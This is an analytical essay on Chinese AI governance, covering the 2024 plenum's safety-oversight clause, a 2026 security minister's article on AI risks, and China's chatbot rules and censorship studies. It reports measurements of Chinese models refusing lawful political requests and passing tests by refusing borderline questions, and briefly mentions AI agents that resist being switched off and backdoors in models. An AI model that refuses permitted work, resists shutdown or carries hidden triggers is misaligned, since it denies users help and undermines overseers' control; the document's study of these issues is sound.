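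The clause's placement is weaker evidence than Sheehan's confidence suggests. The item just before AI is cybersecurity, and the National Security Law puts "unlawful or harmful information" in the same article as hacking. The next paragraph of the decision is about "social governance", including Party-led management of neighbourhoods and villages. The drafters may also have put AI after cybersecurity because both involve computers. Still, they did not put the clause in the decision's paragraphs on online opinion or ideological work.

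### What was new

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that the plenum had called for monitoring of AI safety "for the first time". In his interview with Colville, Sheehan made the narrower claim that the call was the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-ranking policy document. China Media Project traces the idea of an oversight system to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023.

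The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 already had a heading that called for "an AI security supervision and evaluation system". Seven years later, the Central Committee asked for almost the same thing, without the word "evaluation". The omission probably means little, since regulators can hardly supervise a technology without evaluating it. The Central Committee still wrote "establish", which suggests that the leaders did not think the government had built the system in the meantime.

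The main change was that the request came from a higher authority. China's cabinet had made it in 2017 in a plan for AI alone, but in 2024 the Central Committee made it in a programme that Party committees throughout the country had to carry out. A provincial official with no interest in AI would find the Third Plenum's decision much harder to ignore than a heading in the 2017 plan.

The State Council's earlier document was a development plan, and safety was one of the conditions for reaching its goals. The 2024 clause instead appears in a list of public dangers, and nothing in paragraph 51 concerns growth or innovation.

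The deadline for every reform in the decision is 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic. That gave officials five years, which is a long time in AI, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two years before the plenum.

According to NPC Observer, Xi reportedly told the decision's drafters to leave out general reforms and any that the central authorities had already ordered and begun to carry out. If the drafters followed this instruction, they considered AI oversight a new task or one that had stalled. But NPC Observer also found that some of the decision's reforms of the legislature broke this rule, so the AI clause may be another exception.

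The call for AI safety oversight was also a small part of a programme of 300 reform measures, set out in a document of about fifty pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Its inclusion shows that AI safety had become important enough for the leaders to mention, but not that they ranked it above the other measures.

### The official explanations

After a plenum, Party publishers issue books to teach officials how to understand the text. One is *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, from Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press. The first publisher belongs to the Party's Propaganda Department and the second to its Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers. CSIS has translated part of the book into English. Question 97 is about why China needs a system to regulate AI safety. The translators seem to have found *anquan*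 difficult, because they translated the same Chinese words as "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the sentence below it.

The answer begins with the rapid development of AI, especially large models and generative AI. It warns that AI could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade people's privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It also predicts effects on government management, economic security, social stability and global governance. It does not mention AI escaping human control or being used to make weapons.

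This list is not new either, since the State Council's 2017 plan named jobs, law, privacy and international norms in the same order. The text also repeats Xi's 2018 request to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". This may be because the old dangers still seemed to be the main ones, or because reusing approved wording was safer than describing new dangers. In either case, readers can learn little from the list about how the leaders' thinking had changed by 2024.

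The authors are more original on economic growth. They want China to learn from past cases of developing first and dealing with the consequences later. They say regulators should examine each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots and deal with them promptly. They also warn of "unpredictable security risks", which could include loss of control, although they do not say so.

Their remaining argument is about China's position in the world. They point out that the United States has set standards for AI, the European Union has written regulations and Britain has held a summit. They want China to help lead the global governance of AI, and they object to "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), a common description of American restrictions on technology exports. In their view, a domestic system of oversight would also strengthen China's claim to write international rules.

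Two well-known accounts of the Party's thinking disagree, though both apparently rely on this answer, since their wording closely matches question 97. The Economist quoted a study guide for Party officials to support its view that Xi takes seriously the "doomers", who believe that unchecked AI threatens humanity's survival. Sheehan described an official explainer that mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but made no explicit reference to the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss.

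If The Economist was quoting this text, its translation made the passage more dramatic. In its version, the guide tells China to abandon "uninhibited growth" that comes at the expense of safety. The Chinese term, *cufang zengzhang* (粗放增长), is a stock phrase in economic policy for growth that relies on using more resources instead of using them better, and CSIS translates it as "extensive growth". In The Economist's version, AI must also always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". The Chinese text says that AI has a bearing on humanity's fate, but as an introduction to its argument about global governance. The call for controllable AI comes earlier, at the end of the discussion of growth.

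The Economist adds that Xi "is said to have personally edited" the guide. That would make the guide much better evidence of his views, but the magazine gives no source for the claim. Sheehan's description is closer to the Chinese text than The Economist's, but The Economist is right that the guide calls for regulators to act before harm occurs.

The best official evidence of a concern with frontier AI is an opinion article published soon afterwards in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper. According to Sheehan, the article stressed the possible safety risks of large models and called for both research into "frontier safety technology" and technology for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". This is much closer to the language of AI safety researchers than anything in question 97. But an opinion article cannot establish what the Central Committee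 meant, and most of what Sheehan quotes concerns research, which the government could fund without regulating anyone.

Some Chinese scholars read the clause more broadly. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, agree that the new system is a response to AI's security risks, but they also see it as a first step that could remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of economic growth. They want the government to lead regulation, with help from markets and communities. Zhang works at an institute of industrial economics in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which may explain his interest in growth. Although he and Li were writing to explain the plenum's message, they treated AI safety as part of a general reform of government.

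### Public danger, social harm or political control?

The decision best supports the view that the leaders had large-scale danger to the public in mind, because it lists AI with disasters, industrial accidents and biological hazards and deals with online content elsewhere. This doesn't show that they feared losing control of AI. They could have listed it because a faulty system might cause a chemical accident, shut down a power grid or give thousands of patients the wrong treatment. The Economist is probably right that the clause refers to AI's "potential to endanger humans", but that phrase covers many kinds of danger, including tainted food, which appears in the same paragraph.

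The best evidence that the clause covers broader social harms, such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy, is the study guide, which names them directly. But these harms do not fit paragraph 51. Officials do not handle unemployment with emergency commands and accident investigations, and the decision has a separate paragraph on employment. The guide was meant to explain the clause to officials in every field, which may be why it lists every familiar worry about AI.

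Some evidence also supports the view that the clause is about political control. Part XIII begins with Xi's security doctrine, and the guide describes AI security as an important part of it. The guide also mentions social stability, which the Party regards as a political matter.

But the authors do not usually hide the Party's political aims. In their answer on foreign-related security, two questions later, they tell officials to protect the Party's "leadership and ruling status". They did not write this about AI. The drafters also did not need the oversight clause for censorship, since paragraph 40 already covers online opinion and generative AI. Political security therefore seems more like the background to the clause than its subject, although officials could later use a system of AI oversight for political purposes.

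The leaders may have had no single danger in mind. The Economist reported in August 2024 that Chinese agencies disagreed over AI. The industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while most security officials thought falling behind the United States was more dangerous. The science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, and the disagreements had delayed a national AI law. All of them could accept a clause that did not define AI safety. That would explain why the drafters kept it short and vague, though there is no direct evidence that this was their reason.

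### What the leaders left open

The Central Committee did not say which agency should run the system. That omission matters more for AI than for food or workplace safety, which already have regulators. Several agencies wanted to lead on AI, and the clause favored none of them. It also gave regulators no new powers to inspect a model, delay its release or punish its developer, and set no budget.

The clause also doesn't specify which AI systems it covers. Regulators could apply it only to the most powerful models, or to every factory robot and medical program in the country. The Central Committee didn't say whether oversight should begin during research or only when a product reaches the public. The Economist thought the decision might lead to restrictions on AI research, but the clause's twelve characters don't require them.

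Some of this vagueness is normal in such a document. In paragraph 60, the last in the decision, the Central Committee tells departments and regions to set the tasks and timetable for the reforms, "designate competent departments" for each one, and define their responsibilities. Officials therefore had to choose a regulator for AI safety after the plenum.

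## Why does the Party think AI could threaten its rule?

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, openly described AI as a danger to the Party on 13 September 2026, in an article for the CAC's magazine. The Central Committee had not done so when it called for AI oversight in July 2024. Chen wrote that "hostile forces" were using generative AI to spread political rumours and set people against each other, and that this directly threatened China's political security. His fear follows from the Party's older belief that a government falls once its people lose faith in it. It is based much less on known attacks, since he described none when he set out this risk.

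### From a rumour to an uprising

The sequence of events the Party fears begins with cheaper propaganda. To flood Chinese social media, a foreign agency used to need many people who could write natural Chinese, but now it can use a language model. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig's (2026) translation of part of Chen's article, describes the resulting text as persuasive, varied, apparently human and cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale. Similar tools make deepfakes, which are fake recordings of real people.

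The material then has to look like the opinion of many people. Chen used the term *zhineng shuijun* (智能水军), or "intelligent water army". "Water army" is Chinese slang for a crowd of paid commenters who pose as ordinary users. Censors can find these commenters fairly easily when they all paste the same message, but a language model can give each account its own style and opinions.

A rumour does the most damage when it spreads faster than officials can respond. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gives the example of a deepfake that convinces people Xi Jinping has made an announcement he never made. People might act on it before officials had noticed the recording, checked it and agreed on a denial.

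Chen's account of the sequence ends with "confrontational sentiments" (translated in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*) and does not mention protests. The step from anger to collective action comes from other official texts. The Party's 2022 textbook on political security warned that "colour revolutions" begin with ideas, and Beijing's city government wanted security assessments for any model with "social mobilisation capabilities". Both texts rest on the assumption that what people read online could bring them onto the streets.

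A campaign of this kind could work even if few people believed any one rumour. *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, describes Chinese campaigns that spread many stories that together wear down the Taiwanese public's trust in its government. Chinese officials accuse their enemies of doing the same and also call it cognitive warfare, meaning an attempt to shape what a population believes and feels.

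Chen blamed both "hostile forces" and "individuals with ulterior motives", who could include Chinese citizens. Party doctrine holds that internal and external threats reinforce each other, so the ministry may suspect foreign involvement in a rumour that started in China.

AI makes the first steps of a campaign from abroad much easier, but it helps less with the later ones. China blocks most foreign social networks and heavily censors its own, so the campaign would still have trouble reaching its audience. It would probably also need a real grievance to draw on, such as unpaid wages, and a language model cannot create one.

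### Chen's article of September 2026

In the title of his article, as Cowhig translates it, Chen called for both stronger security around AI and its "sound and orderly development". He opened with Xi's statements on AI, starting with its importance as a strategic industry, and described innovation as the main driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". He then set out six risks, which the financial news site JRJ reprinted in Chinese.

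The first is that AI "systematically" affects the environment for political security. Chen wrote that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. He also wrote that hostile forces used deepfakes, synthetic text and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" and cognitive warfare against China, directly threatening its political, institutional and ideological security. The three terms overlap, since institutional security concerns the socialist system in particular and ideological security concerns the beliefs that sustain it.

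Chen did not explain how the number of users related to hostile propaganda. Many of them presumably use Chinese chatbots, which already have to follow the Party's content rules. He may have meant only that AI had spread too widely for officials to treat it as a minor matter.

Chen's second risk is cyberattack. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers could now find and exploit software flaws much faster. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The third risk is that foreign spies use AI to steal secrets and that Chinese users leak them by entering sensitive material into foreign products. Chen also mentioned that outsiders could take control of devices running AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

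The fourth risk is that countries ahead in AI will use their lead to hold others back, through export restrictions, control of industry standards and closed-source products. Chen did not name the United States, but *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, interprets the passage as criticism of it. The fifth risk concerns domestic governance and public order. Chen listed biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions and laws that lag behind the technology. The sixth risk is military. Chen cited the United States and Israel's conflict with Iran, in which he thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

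Five of the six risks therefore involve foreign governments or hostile forces, and only the fifth is mainly domestic. Chen did not list people losing control of AI as a risk, although he came fairly close when he described fully automated cyberattack and defence, with AI on both sides. Surprisingly for a minister worried about unrest, he also left out job losses, which the Party's 2024 study guide had put first in its list of harms.

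Chen proposed seven remedies, according to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). The first is the "comprehensive leadership of the Party", including Party control of the internet and data. The second is closer coordination between departments. The others concern early warning, home-grown technology, law, publicity and international cooperation.

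Chen wanted an "AI security supervision platform" (人工智能安全监管平台, *rengong zhineng anquan jianguan pingtai*) to monitor risks and give early warnings. The term matches the wording of the oversight clause except that "platform" replaces "system". The clause had not mentioned monitoring or warnings. Chen also wanted officials to publish regular guides for companies and government departments. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) does not name an agency to run the platform.

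Chen also asked for faster work on specific laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight, China Daily reports. The Central Committee had not said how early oversight should begin, and he evidently wanted it to start during research.

The Central Committee listed AI among dangers to the public. Two years later, the minister responsible for counter-espionage used nearly the same words in an article that put political security first. His article is weak evidence of what the Committee had meant, but it shows how easily officials could use a short clause on public safety for political ends.

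### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Chen had warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare in the same magazine three years earlier, in a September 2023 article on digital security in general. Liu Zhen, in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, quotes him as saying that the "biggest hidden risk" was an attack on critical information infrastructure, which could stop transport or cut off electricity. Chen considered online rumours the most prevalent hazard but ranked them below such an attack.

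The ministry published its own warning about AI that November, the day after Xi met President Joe Biden near San Francisco. It expected AI such as ChatGPT to change the national security landscape, perhaps fundamentally and soon. In *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*, Cai reports the risks as data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military, and does not list political security among them. The ministry called for tighter laws, global governance and a crackdown on crime.

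By July 2025 the state security ministry had moved closer to Chen's later position. It told its WeChat readers that malicious actors could use AI to fabricate disinformation and incite ideological confrontation, which Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) presents as a warning to the public. Chen's emphasis was different when he wrote for the CAC's magazine again two months later. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he thought the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity came from countries that suppressed its technology industry and tried to block its international cooperation.

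In April 2026 Chen published a long article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In the English version by the newsletter Sinocism, Chen (2026) still treated subversion and AI as largely separate subjects. In a passage on ideology and culture, he accused "international anti-China forces" of targeting the Party's leadership and the socialist system, but did not mention AI. He mentioned it later, in a passage on technology and war that described competition between the great powers as "close-quarters combat". MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) therefore treated the article as a warning about military AI.

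Chen also listed five military uses of AI in the Iran conflict, the last being "cognitive intelligent shaping". He used nearly the same list in September, under his sixth risk. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, highlights his call in *Qiushi* for security work to move "from reactive response toward early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping". The supervision platform would be one way to do this for AI.

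The main change in September was that Chen now described AI as a tool of subversion and put this danger ahead of cyberattack and war. He also presented it as already happening, whereas the ministry had warned in 2025 of what malicious actors could do. In his fifth risk, Chen still used *keneng* (可能), or "may", when he wrote that algorithms could amplify social bias, but he did not use it about hostile forces and political rumours.

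The order of the list may matter less than it seems, because Party writing on security customarily puts political security first. The 2023 article was also about computer networks, a subject that naturally raises concerns about the power grid. The minister's later article devoted to AI is a stronger sign of change, because he had once treated AI as one cyber danger among several.

### How strong is the evidence?

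The public evidence for Chen's first risk is thin. When describing it, he did not identify a rumour, a foreign agency or an incident, or estimate how many people had seen false material or changed their minds because of it. His two figures measure only how much Chinese people use AI. Chan's example is hypothetical. The ministry may have better evidence that it keeps secret, as intelligence services do, but outsiders cannot assess it, and the ministry has an interest in making citizens wary of foreigners.

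There is more evidence that governments use such methods, though it comes from campaigns that China is accused of running. Citing research at Vanderbilt University, an unnamed Taiwanese official told Taipei Times (2025) that GoLaxy, a company with ties to the Chinese military, had used generative AI to study personal data it collected from 5,000 Taiwanese on social media. GoLaxy appeared to be building psychological profiles of their political leanings, values and religious beliefs so that propagandists could tailor their messages. The official also linked this work to disinformation and deepfakes in Taiwan's 2024 elections. Taiwan's government is a party to the conflict, so its claims need independent support.

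It is much harder to tell whether the campaigns work. FPRI found that Taiwanese who got information from influencers, online creators and fan pages, all of which Chinese campaigns target heavily, agreed more with China's narratives. The correlation was strong, but people who already agreed with China may have chosen those sources. Even a campaign that changed opinions would be far from causing a revolt.

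Taiwan is also a poor guide to what would happen in China. It has an open internet and competitive elections, so a foreign campaign can reach voters there much more easily. However, censorship may make some Chinese readers more willing to believe a rumour, because they do not expect official media to report bad news.

A campaign might get around the censors by taking over real accounts. In September 2026, programmers in California said they had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, according to AFP's report in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. If released, it could compromise millions of WeChat accounts. People would then receive false messages from the accounts of friends and relatives, whom they trust more than strangers. In that case, a cyberattack, Chen's second risk, would help bring about the first.

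Under Chinese security doctrine, officials should act before a threat develops, so a lack of known cases would not reassure them. Preparing is reasonable, because the tools exist and other governments face similar campaigns. But Chen claimed that hostile forces were already using AI to threaten China's political system, and he published no evidence for this.

### Is AI safety only about the Party's power?

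The article appeared eleven days before Xi was due to meet President Donald Trump in Washington, with AI expected to be on the agenda. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks it shows how Beijing approaches AI safety in general. According to Infobae, he believes China treats AI safety as a matter of rivalry and regards foreign models as an active threat. He also thinks China will never trade its data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

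Most of Chen's article fits this reading. Five of his risks involve foreigners, and his first remedy is Party leadership. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, similarly describes his main concerns as political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Even when Chen called for international cooperation, he opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers".

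However, Chen runs a counter-espionage service, so we would expect him to stress foreign threats. Gao draws a conclusion about the Chinese government from one ministry, although Chinese agencies have disagreed over AI before. His prediction about agreements is more convincing, but it leaves considerable room for cooperation. China could agree with another government on how to test dangerous models without giving up any of its censorship.

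Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, disputes the claim, which she often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party. In an article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, she accepts that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, and quotes Chen as evidence, but argues that they do not explain everything.

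Her best examples have little to do with political opinion. New Chinese rules on companion chatbots are meant to prevent users from harming themselves, and some companies were so worried about complying that they withdrew their products from app stores. In September 2026 a body linked to the CAC published a report on frontier AI that covered attacks on infrastructure and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. A new framework from China's main standards body deals with AI agents that resist being switched off. These documents suggest that officials are concerned about more than rumours and foreign subversion.

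Another of Sacks's examples is less helpful to her case. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested that Baidu's driverless cars threatened their livelihoods, and China's leaders took notice. Sacks explains that the Party sometimes has to respond to public demands to keep its authority, but doing so also protects its rule. If every popular measure counts as regime security, then regime security explains all Chinese policy and the argument has no content. The narrower claim, that officials regulate AI only to control information and resist foreign enemies, can be tested, and the chatbot rules are evidence against it.

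In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says that companies still spend the "overwhelming majority" of their compliance time on political and social content, which supports Sacks's view that censorship is central. He also raises the possibility that the Party will come to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as an equally serious threat.

Other analysts think both sides of this argument give too little weight to China's ambitions. China Media Project argues that the leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's global standing, which the State Council's 2017 plan named as the main benefit. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Chen's article fits her description well, because he blamed most of the dangers on other people's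 use of AI and proposed developing Chinese AI faster as one remedy.

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is hard to explain by any single motive. In the Chinese text, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information and interfere in other countries' political affairs and "social systems". The initiative also calls for keeping AI under human control. Xi had therefore endorsed both concerns three years before Chen's article, in a document that carries more weight than any minister's magazine piece. Gao describes the Ministry of State Security well, but Sacks's account fits the rest of the government better.

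## How do China's chatbot rules control political content?

Chinese regulators acted on the Party's fear of online unrest well before Chen described it in 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, they introduced binding rules for AI companies on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The rules rely on a method that predates chatbots. The government leaves most censorship to technology companies, and the CAC can fine or shut down those that fail to do it, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

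### The rules and what triggers them

The 2022 rules cover services that use algorithms to choose what each user sees, such as news feeds and short-video apps. Their main requirements, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), are that providers file their algorithms with the CAC and do not use them to manipulate opinion.

The rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect on 10 January 2023, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A company that offers tools for making such images, video or voices must verify its users' real names, label the results and file with the CAC.

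The Interim Measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023, issued by seven government bodies including the CAC and the police ministry. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Companies and universities that only do research, or use the technology internally, are exempt. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot blame the user who typed the question. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

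Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC. The Measures do not define this phrase, but a general chatbot with a large audience would easily fit it. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, AI services must register before any public launch.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to give generated text, images, audio and video both a label that people can see or hear and a machine-readable one in the file's metadata. These labels may help officials trace a rumour made with a Chinese product. They do much less against the foreign propagandists Chen described, who can use their own models and leave the labels out.

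### How a company launches a chatbot

A start-up that wants to offer a general chatbot to the public first tests it against a national standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which TC260 proposed and which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's catalogue entry lists it as "recommended". However, according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble registering.

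CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in an earlier draft largely matched existing rules on online content.

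The start-up first checks its training data. It takes a random sample from each website or dataset it wants to use and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. It samples again after collecting the data and then filters everything. It may use foreign material but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic material, though the standard does not specify a ratio.

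It also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group, and must update the list weekly. It then writes three banks of test questions and updates them monthly. The main pass marks are as follows.

| What the company checks | Minimum amount of material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
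| Filtered training data | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) by hand, and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

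The last test prevents the start-up from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. The questions that the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The start-up therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects without saying anything forbidden, which is a strong reason to teach it the official view.

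The next step is registration. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), China now effectively has two registers, one for algorithmic services, which emphasises their effects on behaviour and society, and one for large models, which emphasises technical capabilities. Officials check a company's filing before the company may enter the market. Pan and Xu cite CAC statistics showing that 238 generative AI services completed the process in 2024. Cui, Fang and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (2026) that the total had reached 663 by 1 December 2025.

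After launch, the standard requires the start-up to monitor what users type for forbidden material, suspend users who enter it repeatedly, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and test the model again after important updates. The CAC also carries out its own checks, including a campaign against the "abuse" of AI from April to July 2025. According to the CAC's account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the AI company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

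A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under several existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a foreign service does not comply, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

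Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of the questions many times. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

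Some answers were wrong or evasive instead. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were at least as accurate as the American models by this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The error may not have been deliberate, since models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data.

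Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data alone could explain the refusals, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. If it could, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one tested in a version released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot prove it, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused least. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

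*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese models on 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

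The Chinese models also refused about 60 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with about 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. The pattern held even when the requests favoured the government. The models refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in its support, but 24 per cent of requests that only expressed support. This fits the concern in the Measures with "social mobilization", because a regime that fears crowds has reason to be wary of any it did not organise, including supportive ones.

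The models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often left criticism online and concentrated on posts that could mobilise people. Three of the four models could tell the two apart, correctly classifying 95 per cent of the criticism as not mobilising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because a forbidden answer harms them more than an unnecessary refusal, though they could not rule out effects of training data or ordinary safety training. If they are right, the government loses some complaints that could help it learn about its own failures.

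Refusal rates can also hide censorship because they leave out evasive answers. The models gave evasive answers to 23 per cent of the political requests in Chinese, compared with only 2 per cent in English, so refusal rates underestimate how often Chinese-speaking users fail to get help.

Other results complicate the contrast with American models. Liu and colleagues separately tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models was wider on political requests than on other harmful ones. They estimated a difference of 18 points, but it was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the American models. In the main experiment, American models refused 23 per cent of requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also found that American models sometimes behaved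 as if authoritarian limits on speech applied to users abroad.

How often a chatbot refuses to answer depends heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that between July and September 2025 DeepSeek refused less than 3 per cent of prompts across a wide range of social issues, compared with 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. A user who never asks about such topics might use it for months without noticing any censorship.

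Companies can put the restrictions in the model itself or in the software around it. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of requests involving claims critical of China. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 such requests with a separate filter. Such a filter affects only people who use the company's own service. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 carry over to models that developers have trained on its output, a process called distillation. Chinese political limits can therefore affect users abroad to whom the Measures do not apply.

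### Do the rules test censorship or safety?

Critics say that China has built a system for testing political obedience under the name of safety. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that a service's risk level depends mainly on its power to shape political discourse, not on the harm it could do to individuals. CSET writes that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Party finds objectionable. Pan and Xu, quoting a Carnegie Endowment report, write that the CAC's audits of language models concentrated on how the models answered politically sensitive questions.

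The details of the standard partly support the critics. Only about three of the 31 risks are plainly about protecting the state, but companies must write at least 50 test questions for each of these, compared with 20 for a risk such as invasion of privacy. The compulsory keywords cover political content and discrimination but not privacy. The list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks, help with making weapons, or models that deceive their developers.

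Still, the standard requires as many questions for each discrimination risk as for each subversion risk. Companies must obtain people's consent before training on their personal information, and they check at least 4,000 items of training data for it. Users must be able, in about four clicks, to stop a company from training on their conversations. If a service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit the time minors spend on it. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

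Cui and colleagues provide some evidence that much of the test concerns harms that developers everywhere try to prevent. They put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models, taking most of the questions from a set prepared by Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute. Five of the 11 foreign models passed. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 98 per cent. Chinese models had their largest advantage on questions about the constitution and socialist values, and a much smaller one on commercial matters. However, some models scored well partly by refusing borderline questions, so a pass does not show that a model would give the Party's view when it answers.

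The critics are right about the regulators' priorities, but the rules have also given the government practical ways to inspect AI. It knows which companies offer large models to the public, and it can block a product before release or suspend it afterward. The Measures require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and provide technical help. Few governments have had as much practice checking AI models before release.

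### Could the tests detect other dangers?

The tests would need the fewest changes to deal with chatbots that help criminals. TC260 could add requests for malicious software or weapons to the list of questions that a model must refuse. But the pass marks would have to be much stricter. A company can delete the text and retrain the model if its chatbot insults the Party in one answer out of twenty, but a user who gets usable instructions for a weapon even once can keep them.

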